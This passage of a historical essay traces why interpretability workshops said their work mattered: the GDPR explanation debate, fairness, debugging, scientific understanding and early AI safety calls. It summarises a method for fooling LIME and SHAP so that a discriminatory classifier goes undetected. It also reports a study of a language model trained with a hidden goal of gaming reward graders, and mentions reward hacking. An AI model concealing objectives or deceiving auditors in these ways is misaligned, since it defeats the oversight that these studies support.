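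Wachter and colleagues consider three places in the GDPR where a right to explanation might be. The safeguards in Article 22 don't include one. A recital mentions an explanation, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can't itself be a rule, though it may help to interpret one. During drafting, the European Parliament wanted the right in the binding article, the Council suggested a recital instead, and the Council's approach won. To Wachter and colleagues, leaving the right out of the binding text looks like a deliberate choice.

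Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argue that Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR don't give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. A bank has to give notice under these articles when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, so the notice can only describe the system in general. They read Article 15 as giving a "right to be informed" about how the system functions, but not about the reasons for a particular refusal. They accept that courts might one day read a right to explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires.

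Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that both Oxford papers had neglected the most relevant words. They argued that if the bank owes an applicant meaningful information about the logic of a decision, it owes her an explanation, whatever lawyers call it. Their practical test of "meaningful" was whether a person without technical training could use the information to exercise her other rights, for example to contest the refusal or work out whether she has a claim for discrimination.

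Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining the system and explaining the decision. Most trained models are deterministic, so the same data about an applicant always produce the same answer. If a bank fully explained its model to an applicant, she could run her own data through it and see why she was refused. They added that no model uses special rules for a single case, so there is no separate set of reasons to withhold.

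This is convincing for a small decision tree but less so for a large neural network, which nobody can fully explain. Neither side thinks the GDPR demands a complete explanation. A bank could tell an applicant which features it uses but not how it weights them, and she would learn a little about the system and almost nothing about why she was refused. Selbst and Powles would say that such a list isn't meaningful. The dispute is about how much the word "meaningful" requires, and no court had settled that in 2017.

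The two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wachter and colleagues accepted that people have a right to some information about how a system works, which Selbst and Powles regarded as a right to one type of explanation. Selbst and Powles worried that a company's lawyers would cite the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper to avoid providing even that information.

Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, focused more on whether the right would help people. They reviewed well-known cases of algorithmic harm and found that the GDPR would often have helped little. The right applies only when the decision is fully automated and has significant effects, companies can plead trade secrets, and people may not know that an algorithm was used to judge them. Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy", by analogy with privacy notices that people accept without reading.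 They wanted regulators and civil-society groups to examine whole systems, and pointed to parts of the GDPR that might support this, such as mandatory impact assessments.

### The law caught up slowly

European data-protection authorities said in their guidance that a company should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, but needn't disclose the full algorithm, as Oxford Law Blogs (2018) reported. An earlier draft, which Selbst and Powles cite, said that companies couldn't avoid Article 22 by adding token human involvement to a decision.

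Legislators elsewhere were more willing to use the word "explanation". In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) discuss newer explanation rights in French administrative law and in a draft update to the Council of Europe's data-protection convention, but still argue that individual rights put too much of the burden on the individual.

The Court of Justice ruled on the GDPR question on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile-phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check, and the credit agency wouldn't adequately explain how it had reached its assessment. The court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If a company claims that an explanation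 would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or a data-protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

Selbst and Powles turned out to be correct on the main point. The right to explanation comes from the wording about "meaningful information", and it covers what was done with one person's data as well as how the system works in general. Wachter and her colleagues were at least correct that Article 15 was the most promising place to look for it.

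The judgment also partly supports Wachter and Mittelstadt. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they and Chris Russell repeated that no binding right existed but proposed a type of explanation that companies could give anyway. A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have had to be different for her to get the loan, such as a higher income, without describing the inside of the model. The court suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. This only partly helps interpretability researchers, because a company can find a counterfactual by trying different inputs, without understanding its model at all.

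The EU has since written an explicit right to explanation into the AI Act. Article 86 lets a person ask for clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, but only when the decision significantly affects the person. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, it may not help people much before then.

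Doshi-Velez and Kim's deadline of 2018 was about seven years too early if the right to explanation is dated from the ruling. But the court was interpreting words that had applied since 2018, so their date was arguably correct, though this wasn't clear until the court ruled.

### Organisers who did appeal to law or fairness

This reason appeared in some calls, mostly for events about law or fairness. In December 2016, the day before its workshops started, NIPS held a symposium called *Machine Learning and the Law*. The organisers chose privacy, liability, transparency and fairness as their themes, and wanted researchers to know about new legislation such as the GDPR. One organiser, Adrian Weller, joined the WHI committee the following year. So at least two of the four people behind the 2017 WHI abstract, Weller and Kim, knew the regulatory argument well, but the abstract didn't include it.

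A NeurIPS 2018 workshop on AI in financial services had fairness and explainability in its title. Its organisers wrote that there were ethical and regulatory reasons to prove that lending models are fair and unbiased. This appeal to law differs from Goodman and Flaxman's. A bank satisfying a regulator needs evidence about all of its decisions, and specialists can study that evidence for weeks, whereas a refused applicant needs a few sentences about one decision. A method that serves the bank may therefore be useless to the applicant.

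The lawyers Selbst and Powles presented their argument about the right to explanation at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in 2018. That summer, WHI met alongside a fairness workshop as part of the joint federation.

By 2020, WHI's organisers were treating the law as a source of requirements they needed to learn about. They asked what lawyers need and invited Wachter to speak. This was sensible, given how badly the earlier certainty about the law had turned out.

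The regulatory reason was never prominent in the interpretability calls, so it did not fade from them. It appeared instead in papers, from the beginning, and in workshops on law, finance and fairness. Anyone who inferred the field's motives from citations to the "right to explanation" would overestimate how much the organisers of interpretability workshops relied on it.

### Do explanations reveal discrimination?

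The case for using interpretability to check for discrimination follows from Goodman and Flaxman's dilemma. Deleting race from the data doesn't prevent discrimination, and deleting everything correlated with race can make a model useless. The 2017 version of their paper quotes Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer's observation that a postcode can reveal race and still carry legitimate information about who will repay a loan. If no rule about inputs can separate the two uses, a person has to examine how the model uses the postcode and judge whether that use is legitimate. Doshi-Velez and Kim make a related point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Nobody intended to build gender bias into them, and researchers recognised it only afterwards.

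An explanation of one decision may not show whether a model is fair. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people need a local explanation to justify a specific decision, but a global one, covering the patterns in the whole model, to detect bias. A woman who learns that her postcode lowered her credit score can't tell whether the bank refuses her neighbours more often than equally reliable people elsewhere. Edwards and Veale see the same problem in data-protection law, which gives rights to individuals although algorithms typically do harm by how they classify groups.

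An example from Goodman and Flaxman shows how much a local explanation could miss. They simulated a cautious lender in a population where white and non-white people both had a 95% chance of repaying. The lender estimated each applicant's chance of repaying and made a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around that estimate was above 90%. Each simulated dataset contained 500 people. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, the lender had too few examples to be confident about them and refused them all, while it offered every white applicant a loan.

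Goodman and Flaxman call this "uncertainty bias" and say it highlights the need for explanations people can understand. That is true if the explanation covers the whole procedure, including the cautious rule and the shortage of data. But if the lender reported only how each feature affects the predicted chance of repayment, race would probably look almost irrelevant, because in this population it is. Simply comparing approval rates would expose the problem at once.

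Nobody in that simulation was trying to hide anything, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) looked at what a dishonest company could do. LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining a black box from outside. Roughly, they alter one person's record in many ways and see how the model's answers change, to estimate how much each feature mattered. Many of the altered records don't resemble any real person's, and Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness.

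"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes a deliberately racist classifier for COMPAS, a dataset on 6,172 criminal defendants. The classifier labelled defendants high-risk purely because they were African-American. The researchers also trained a detector to distinguish real records from the artificial ones that the explanation methods LIME and SHAP generate. The combined system applied the racist rule to records it classed as real, and a harmless rule based on an invented feature unrelated to race to those it classed as artificial. Because LIME and SHAP mostly received outputs from the harmless rule, they tended to report the invented feature as the important one. The trick also worked on data about crime in 1,994 communities and about 1,000 German loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, particularly when the harmless rule used two features.

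This is a serious problem for anyone who would let a company explain its own black box to a regulator. It doesn't show that ordinary explanations usually hide discrimination, since the deception takes effort and intent. One technical reply is to generate altered records that look more like those of real people, so that the detector can't tell altered records from real ones. A more direct reply is to read the model itself, as Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. An inspector would find the detector by reading the code, but not by testing the system from outside.

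The same inspector could also ignore the explanations and count the high-risk labels by race. Every African-American defendant got one and nobody else did, so the count would have revealed the discrimination. European guidance on the GDPR already leans toward this kind of testing. In its table of EU provisions, *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) lists the information under Article 15 as something for individuals, with transparency as its goal. It lists testing for discriminatory results separately, as a job for designers, programmers and certifiers. But a count doesn't show why the groups differ or what to change, so they would still want to look inside the model to find out.

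## When did debugging and scientific understanding become reasons of their own?

Some people look inside a model to fix it or learn from it, rather than to reassure a doctor or satisfy a court. An engineer wants to know what is wrong with it. A criminologist hopes it has picked up something true about crime. A linguist wants to know how a network handles grammar, even if nobody ever uses the network. Workshop organisers often described all of these aims with words like "understanding" and "insight", but the aims need different evidence. The engineer has to show that the model improved, the linguist that the account of the network is correct, and the criminologist, whose task is hardest, that the pattern holds in the world as well as in the model.

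### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers on a project called Cost-Effective Health Care built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez put this rule near the start of the slides for their 2017 tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and explained that it arose because doctors had treated patients with asthma aggressively and the treatment had worked.

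Rich Caruana and colleagues made the case famous in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project's best model was a neural network, which scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The score is the probability that a model ranks a patient who died as riskier than one who survived. The asthma rule appeared in a different model, made of readable if-then rules. The researchers reasoned that the network had probably learned the same pattern from the same records, along with others nobody would notice, so they chose logistic regression for real patients.

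This became the standard argument for reading a model to find its faults. On one slide, Kim and Doshi-Velez ask, "What else did it learn?!" Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same extra care and the rule predicted their survival correctly. The harm would begin only when a hospital used the scores to decide whom to admit. But anyone who knows a little medicine can see the danger by reading the rule.

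The argument is good, but the example is unusually favourable to it. The researchers found the rule in a model that was already readable, rather than by explaining a black box. They also knew the rule was dangerous because it is well known that asthma is bad for the lungs. They might have missed a rule about some obscure enzyme.

Whether the rule is a fault or a discovery depends on what people want the model for. The rule was true, since asthmatic patients in those hospitals did die less often. A medical researcher could take that as a hint that aggressive treatment works.

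Kim and Doshi-Velez used the asthma rule to illustrate safety and listed debugging separately, as finding out why a system doesn't work in order to fix it. Debugging was not one of the five scenarios in the paper they wrote earlier that year, so they seem to have made it a separate reason within a few months. Their definition starts from a known failure, but nobody had seen the pneumonia model fail. Diagnosing a fault that someone has noticed is much easier than searching for one that nobody suspects, and the evidence on explanations differs a great deal between the two tasks.

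### Learning about crime from a model

In the abstract for the 2016 NeurIPS workshop *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, Andrew Gordon Wilson, Been Kim and William Herlands wrote that interpretation helps people understand "our data and predictions" and build more effective models. Their example is a model that forecasts crime over long distances. They argued that interpreting what the model has learned could give people insight into the process behind the crimes and help them design better public policy. If the model predicted well because it had learned how the geometry of crime clusters affects later crimes, researchers could use that knowledge to build a better model.

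Suppose a model trained on burglary reports relies on the shapes of clusters. Long, thin clusters along a main road tend to spread further along it, while round ones stay where they are. In response, a city might change the lighting or patrols along main roads. A modeller might feed the shape of each cluster directly into the next model so that it doesn't have to relearn the pattern.

People read the model in this example because it works, not because they need to debug it. The workshop's main reason for interpretability is therefore learning about the world, with more accurate prediction as a second benefit. The organisers confirm this by emphasising methods that find structure offering "new fundamental insights into the data".

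The weak step is inferring facts about the world from the model. The model learns from reported burglaries, and people who live near main roads may report more of them. A criminologist couldn't tell from the model alone whether the pattern reflects burglary or reporting, and would need other evidence, such as a survey of victims. Likewise, in the asthma case, the explanation for the low death rate came from people who knew how the hospitals treated asthma, not from the model.

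The papers at the 2016 workshop had more varied aims than its abstract described. Nuit Blanche's *#NIPS2016* (2016), a blog post that collects the papers' abstracts, introduces them with questions about whether people can understand models' biases and tell when models fail. One paper describes a way to find a classifier's faults by searching all possible subgroups for those whose risk it overestimates or underestimates. Another describes research on numerical representations of tweets, using classifiers to test whether the representations contain properties such as length or the presence of hashtags. A third applies an explanation method to chemical structures so that chemists can accept or reject a model's reasons for predicting how well a fuel will perform.

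### Debugging gets its own workshops

WHI's organisers had already listed debugging as a topic, but in May 2019 a whole ICLR workshop was devoted to it. *Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2019) said its organisers knew of no earlier workshop that had brought the relevant researchers together. It started with models used for decisions about jobs, bail, parole and loans. It said that "certain safety challenges" limited the use of such models, and that a key challenge was to find and correct systematic patterns of mistakes before deployment.

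The workshop organisers took the idea of debugging from software engineering. When an ordinary program gets a sum wrong, a programmer can usually trace the error to a line of code, change that line and rerun the tests. A trained network has no such line, because the error may be spread over millions of weights or come from the training data. The organisers wanted comparable tools for machine learning.

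The organisers invited work on four approaches: interpretability, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement), visualisation, and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail). Interpretability was in a weaker position here than at WHI, because an engineer who only wants to find faults has no reason to prefer an explanation to a good test. Cynthia Rudin went further in her invited talk, "Don't debug your black box, replace it".

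Adebayo and colleagues also asked how anyone could be sure that a debugging method finds "true" errors, and suggested learning from how statisticians handle multiple testing. For example, an engineer who checks a perfectly sound model on 1,000 subgroups at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about 50 false alarms.

The e-mailed call, ICLR (2019), lists "Debugging via interpretability" first among its topics. It also lists one organiser, Jacob Steinhardt, as affiliated with the Open Philanthropy Project and OpenAI. Readers who know those organisations may see a broader concern behind "safety challenges", but the examples are jobs, bail, parole and loans, so both texts are level 1 on the explicitness scale.

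A NeurIPS workshop in December 2021 was intended only for developers and researchers who need to debug their own models. Its abstract on the NeurIPS site, *eXplainable AI approaches for debugging and diagnosis*, says that experts in healthcare and justice must be able to validate a model before deployment. It also says that developers work by trial and error, guided by overall scores and old benchmarks that reveal little about what a model can do, and that debugging is "a nightmare for practitioners". The workshop's own site, XAI4Debugging (2021), leaves out healthcare and justice. The site's text is level 0, and the abstract barely reaches level 1.

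Developers were a sensible audience. They know more about models than the people who estimated apartment prices in the experiments on trust, and they can retrain a faulty model or clean its data. Choosing them also lets researchers test whether explanations help with debugging, by planting a fault in a model, giving developers an explanation and seeing whether they find the fault.

### Do explanations help people find faults?

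The best-known evidence that explanations help comes from students who stopped trusting a wolf detector once they saw that it was relying on snow. Julius Adebayo, who co-organised the ICLR workshop, has run harder tests. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim, deliberately built several kinds of defective image classifier. In one, the background of a picture revealed the answer. In others, they mislabelled training examples or reset part of a trained network to random values. They then examined feature attributions, which mark the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the prediction.

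The attributions showed that the classifier relied on backgrounds but did not conclusively identify mislabelled examples. Some methods produced much the same picture even after the experimenters reset the network's upper layers, so those methods could hardly reveal a fault in those layers. The experimenters also asked people whether a classifier was good enough to sell. Participants mostly relied on its predictions and failed to use the attributions to recognise defective models.

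Adebayo's invited talk at the 2021 workshop, as listed by XAI4Debugging, was called "Detecting model reliance on spurious signals is challenging for post hoc explanation approaches". A spurious signal is one that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general, like the snow. The corresponding paper by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues came out in 2022. They added artificial signals to sets of images, trained models that demonstrably relied on them, and compared these with models that didn't. They tested three kinds of explanation:

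- **Feature attribution** was also the subject of the 2020 tests.
- **Concept activation** measures whether the model responds to a concept that the user has named.
- **Training-point ranking** finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

All three did badly when the user didn't know in advance which signal to look for, especially when it was a blurred background, which has no particular spot to highlight. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a spurious signal when it didn't, so a developer could waste time repairing a sound model.

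These results undermine the more ambitious half of the asthma argument, which is that explanations can reveal faults nobody suspects. A developer who already suspects that a model relies on snow can probably confirm it with an explanation. But Kim and Doshi-Velez asked what else the model had learned, and the explanations were least useful for finding such unsuspected faults.

Defenders of attribution methods can question the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, had reported that some attribution maps hardly change when researchers randomise a network's weights. At the same 2021 workshop where Adebayo spoke, Gal Yona presented *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, written with Daniel Greenfeld. They argued that the choice of tasks had confounded this check, and that some of the apparent failures came from the tasks rather than the methods. This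 is a fair objection to the 2018 check, but it doesn't explain why people overlooked defective models in 2020. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that nobody has a good way to evaluate attribution maps, and they don't claim that the maps work well.

A more practical defence is that different faults need different tools. For instance, researchers have had better results with mislabelled data by ranking training examples. This is reasonable, but a developer then has to guess the type of fault before choosing a tool.

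The strongest favourable result comes from language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to do whatever it had learned that automated graders reward. Four teams who knew nothing about this goal investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

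Here experts found a fault they hadn't been told to look for, which the image studies suggested would be difficult. But the successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The result also comes from only one model with one planted goal. Debugging looks like a fairly good reason for interpretability when specialists have several tools and full access to the model, but a considerably weaker one when a developer has only a heat map.

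### Networks as things to study

Language researchers held a workshop motivated by scientific understanding before there was one motivated by debugging. BlackboxNLP first met in Brussels in 2018, at a conference on natural language processing (NLP). Linzen (2018) announced it in *29.2149, Calls*, on a mailing list for linguists. He wrote that neural networks had made language systems more accurate "at the cost of our understanding of the system", and asked what representations and computations a network learns. Linzen and his co-organisers, Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała, wanted to bring together people trying to "peek inside the neural network black box".

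This call doesn't mention doctors, judges or borrowers, and the organisers don't explain why losing understanding is bad, presumably because linguists would not need telling. Their topics are research methods, several of them borrowed from the study of people and brains. One is to give a network chosen inputs and infer what grammar it has learned. For example, a researcher can check whether a network gives a higher probability to "are" or "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". A network that has learned only to match the verb to the nearest noun will wrongly favour "is". Another is probing, which means training a small classifier on a network's activations to see whether the classifier can recover, say, the grammatical number of the subject.

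*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019), a report on the workshop, describes the workshop's subject as the inner workings of neural models of language and the representations they acquire. At the 2016 NIPS workshop, by contrast, a network was a means of learning about crime.

The organisers changed the calls gradually:

- For BlackboxNLP (2019), they added ways to explain specific decisions, adversarial examples, open-source tools, and the question of how anyone knows that an analysis is valid.
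- They kept the same description for BlackboxNLP (2020), and Pinter (2021), in *BlackboxNLP 2021 (at EMNLP)*, sent it out again.
- In BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and interpreting neural networks for NLP* (2022), they rewrote the description as a series of questions.
- By BlackboxNLP (2023), they had added mechanistic interpretability to the topics.
- In the call for BlackboxNLP (2024), they repeated the 2023 description and topics and gave submission deadlines in 2023 for a workshop in November 2024.

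Those wrong dates suggest that the organisers were copying an old file, so the unchanged sentences are weak evidence, as is the opening that WHI reused in 2020. The committee's welcome message has the same problem. In BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2023), the committee wrote that the need to understand these systems was "more pertinent than ever", and it repeated the phrase two years later.

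The call for BlackboxNLP (2025) opens with the same complaint as the first call, in 2018, that models perform better but are harder to understand. The 2018 organisers then asked what networks learn. The 2025 organisers repeat that question and add three more: how to define and measure the desirable properties of an interpretable model, how to build models that have more of them, and what interpretability tools reveal about inductive biases (a system's tendencies to learn one pattern over another from the same data). The new topics include steering what large language models produce, uncovering how they reason, and "Insights into LLM Failures".

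The topics of steering and failures bring the workshop closer to engineering, and someone worried about safety could easily submit a paper under either. But the organisers don't mention any harm, and the version of BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) on the workshop's own site omits both topics. None of the descriptions from 2018 to 2025 mentions safety, alignment or deception, and all of them are level 0.

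Safety reached the workshop through the people who submitted papers. The proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025) list 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. Six of the 54 titles mention jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), misalignment, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The organisers clearly had no objection to the subject, since they had also invited Catherine Olsson, of the AI company Anthropic, to speak in 2022. They may have thought that curiosity was reason enough for this audience, or seen no reason to change a call for papers that already attracted submissions, which rose from 66 in 2023 to 99 in 2025.

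*CogInterp*, the abstract for a 2025 NeurIPS workshop on "cognitive interpretability", makes a similar appeal to science. It says that understanding what models can do, and which internal processes make that possible, is a "timely and critical challenge". It places this work between behavioural tests and mechanistic interpretability.

For example, a behavioural test of addition measures how often a model adds two numbers correctly, while a mechanistic study identifies the components involved. A cognitive account would describe the procedure, such as whether the model carries digits or estimates the answer and then corrects the last digit. CogInterp's *Call for Papers* also asks which cues, biases and heuristics affect a model's performance, as psychologists have long asked about people. It mentions no danger, so the abstract is level 0.

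| Text | Main aim | Also mentioned | Explicitness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016, Complex Systems | Learning about the world | More accurate models | 0 |
| BlackboxNLP, 2018–2021 | Understanding networks | Explaining single decisions (from 2019) | 0 |
| BlackboxNLP, 2022–2025 | Understanding networks | More interpretable models; failures (2025) | 0 |
| ICLR 2019, debugging | Finding faults | Discrimination | 1 |
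| NeurIPS 2021, debugging (abstract) | Finding faults | Validation by experts | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2021, debugging (workshop site) | Finding faults | Improving models | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2025, CogInterp | Understanding networks | Knowing what models can do | 0 |

### A reason that is hard to refute

An organiser who promises that explanations will help developers find faults, or that doctors will use predictions more safely, is making a testable claim. Adebayo's experiments could count against the first. An organiser who wants to understand what networks learn hasn't promised a practical benefit, so a user study can't refute that reason. The work succeeds if a probe shows that a network represents grammatical number, and finding nothing is also a result.

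Scientific understanding can be a legitimate goal without practical benefits, as it is in astronomy, but pursuing it for its own sake removes a useful check. An engineer with a wrong theory of a bug soon finds out when the repair doesn't work, while a researcher with a wrong theory of a network may never find out if the theory sounds plausible and nobody tries to use it.

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos made a similar criticism in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020). Morcos had been an invited speaker at BlackboxNLP the year before. They argued that researchers relied too much on intuition, for instance by looking at attribution maps or at the inputs that excite a single neuron and deciding that the result made sense. This had sometimes produced an illusion of progress. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. Individual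 findings should therefore be open to refutation, even if the scientific motive for the research is not.

BlackboxNLP's organisers have since made much the same complaint. Since 2019 they had included how to tell whether an analysis is valid in a long list of topics, but BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) devotes a special track to reproducing well-known results. It cites recent evidence that popular methods can give plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks, which haven't learned anything. It also mentions "interpretability illusions", findings about a model that may hold only for the dataset on which they were first observed.

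Even an untrained network's activations contain a scrambled version of its input, so a probe (a classifier trained on those activations) may learn to unscramble it and recover the grammar itself. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the network had learned the grammar. One remedy is to run the same probe on a random network and count only the difference between the two results. The organisers ask for controls like this, along with effect sizes and tests on other datasets and models. They admit that such papers are usually hard to publish.

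## When did AI safety and catastrophic risk first appear in the calls?

Organisers of interpretability workshops first mentioned AI safety in 2017, in the calls for two events at NIPS. Existential risk first came up in 2022, in an announcement for a workshop on safety. None of the interpretability calls found from 2016 to 2023 mentions existential risk.

One date isn't enough, because the two subjects could meet in either direction. Safety researchers could ask for work on interpretability, or interpretability researchers could give safety as a reason for theirs. The earliest texts found are:

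- **An interpretability call that names AI safety:** autumn 2017, for the NIPS symposium *Interpretable Machine Learning* and for the NIPS workshop on safety-critical environments.
- **A safety workshop that asks for interpretability:** December 2017, at the NIPS workshop *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, whose organisers called it "transparency to human inspection".
- **An interpretability call that names alignment or deception:** none found up to 2023.
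- **An interpretability call that names catastrophic or existential harm:** none found up to 2023.

These answers depend on which texts survive. Another call could change any of them, and the one for the first WHI is still missing.

### Safety at two interpretability events

The NIPS symposium took place on 7 December 2017. The committee included Andrew Gordon Wilson and William Herlands, who had run the 2016 workshop on complex systems with Been Kim, and the call repeats the earlier example about forecasting crime almost word for word. The committee added that black-box models won't be enough to make self-driving cars safe, because engineers will need ways of "understanding their rare but costly mistakes".

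A car's vision system might mistake the white side of a lorry for the sky, but only in low winter sun. Test drivers could cover a million kilometres without meeting that combination. Engineers who could inspect how the system works might notice that it recognises lorries mainly by their dark wheels, and guess that it would fail when glare hides the wheels. This is the debugging argument again, applied to mistakes that can kill people. Here the system has the goal its developers intended but makes an error in pursuing it. Alignment researchers also worry about systems that competently do something their developers never wanted.

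The text reaches level 2 on the explicitness scale because the call lists "Safe AI and AI Ethics" as the fourth of nine topics, between automatic scientific discovery and causality. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the abstract on the conference site, includes safe AI among nine areas for which interpreting models has "profound implications". The organisers don't explain what the implications for safe AI are, so the car example is their only real argument about safety. None of the 25 titles in the proceedings, also called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, mentions safety or alignment, though authors could choose not to be included.

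The sentence about the car is also too confident. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of aircraft collision avoidance suggests that thorough study and testing can sometimes be enough without interpretability. Driving may be too messy for that, but the organisers would have to argue it. They did treat the general question as open, since they invited papers for or against interpretability and scheduled a debate.

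Alessandra Tosi, Alfredo Vellido and Mauricio Álvarez held their workshop, *Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments*, at NIPS the next day. They begin their e-mailed call with the law, writing that the GDPR gives citizens a right to an explanation and that this "could jeopardize the use of any machine learning method" that people can't understand, at least where it affects individuals. Interpretability calls generally don't mention regulation, and this one is the clearest exception. The organisers presented the right as settled, although Wachter and colleagues had disputed it in January, and they expected the GDPR to take effect in April 2018, a month before it did.

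The organisers' examples of safety-critical environments included intensive care units, streets where vehicles move among crowds, and factories where people work beside robots. They argued that the law puts interpretability "at the forefront", particularly in such places. This argument is incomplete, because an explanation helps a person contest a decision but doesn't stop a robot arm from hitting a worker. The organisers could have added the car argument from the day before, but they relied on the law.

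At least one of their speakers, Saria (2017), doubted that interpretability would be enough and titled her talk *Is interpretability and explainability enough for safe and reliable decision making?*

The call's phrase "unintended and harmful behaviour" probably comes from AI safety research. The organisers list preventing such behaviour under the heading "Complainants and liability in data driven industries". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges from poor design, and Dario Amodei was one of the workshop's speakers. Two of the paper's five research problems come from giving a system the wrong objective. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. If the organisers did borrow the phrase, they used it to discuss lawsuits rather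 than wrong objectives.

The call is mostly level 1. It reaches level 2, only just, because "Reinforcement learning and safety in AI" is among the topics.

### What the safety workshops asked for

By then, safety researchers had been holding workshops at the same conferences for over a year. In April 2016, Steinhardt (2016) asked in *ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* how humans could "meaningfully monitor" large systems, judge for themselves whether the systems still worked well, and intervene when they didn't. Two of the six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI systems far more capable than people. But the call's examples are self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants.

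The organisers didn't mention interpretability, though it would be an obvious way to judge whether a system still works. Their workshop, the first *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, took place in New York on 23 June 2016, the day WHI first met at the same conference. Workshops on the two subjects fell on the same day again on 9 December, when the interpretability workshop and the second *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* both began at eight in the morning, according to the NIPS (2016) workshop book.

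The call for the December workshop is more explicit. Steinhardt (2016), in *NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*, asked how to deploy autonomous systems safely "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". In April the organisers had asked for better monitoring, but in December they considered what to do when people can't monitor the systems. They also added value learning as a theme, which includes whether a system reflects its users' values. The call is therefore level 3, up from level 1 in April. The shorter abstract on the conference site includes the sentence about infeasible monitoring but omits value learning.

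The word "existential" appears in the December call in the name of a sponsor, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. A sponsor's name isn't a reason for doing research, so it doesn't affect the level. CSER was open about its own purpose in *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, a short notice about the event. It counted 29 papers "in AI safety" and explained that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field".

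The reliability workshop's programme suggests that it covered ordinary engineering problems and wasn't just a respectable name for work on dangerous AI. It included talks on testing machine-learning software, fooling image classifiers, and the next generation of aircraft collision avoidance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a report on the conference that counted the interpretability workshop as near-term safety and described the reliability workshop as "also" covering long-term problems. That seems about right, because a method that helps a surgical assistant detect unfamiliar situations might also help with much more capable systems, and the organisers could sincerely want both.

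Adrian Weller co-organised *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* at both ICML and NIPS in 2016, and signed a call about systems that people can't monitor. He joined the WHI committee the following year. In the 2017 WHI abstract, the ICML organisers went no further than hoping that doctors and judges could use predictions safely. Four people wrote the abstract, so it is little evidence of Weller's own view, but at least one of them had very likely heard of the safety literature.

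The reliability workshop ran once more, at ICML in 2017, and its call, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (2017), again gave cars and surgical assistants as examples. That December, Steinhardt and two of his 2016 colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud, ran a successor at NeurIPS, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, with David Krueger and Anca Dragan. In the abstract, they compare AI systems to employees with bad incentives and note that learning agents often "hack" the reward their designers specify.

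This is also the earliest safety text found that calls for interpretability, though only in passing. The organisers list ways to engineer reliable systems, including adversarial training (practice on inputs designed to cause mistakes), learners that recognise when they don't know something, and "transparency to human inspection". They don't explain what people would look for.

In 2019 interpretability got its own entry. SafeML was a workshop at ICLR, which, as Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, confirms, had topic-based workshops that year for the first time. The organisers divided safety into three areas:

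- **Specification** means defining the purpose of the system.
- **Robustness** means designing the system to withstand disturbances.
- **Assurance**, according to *SafeML ICLR 2019*, is "monitoring, understanding and controlling system activity before and during its operation".
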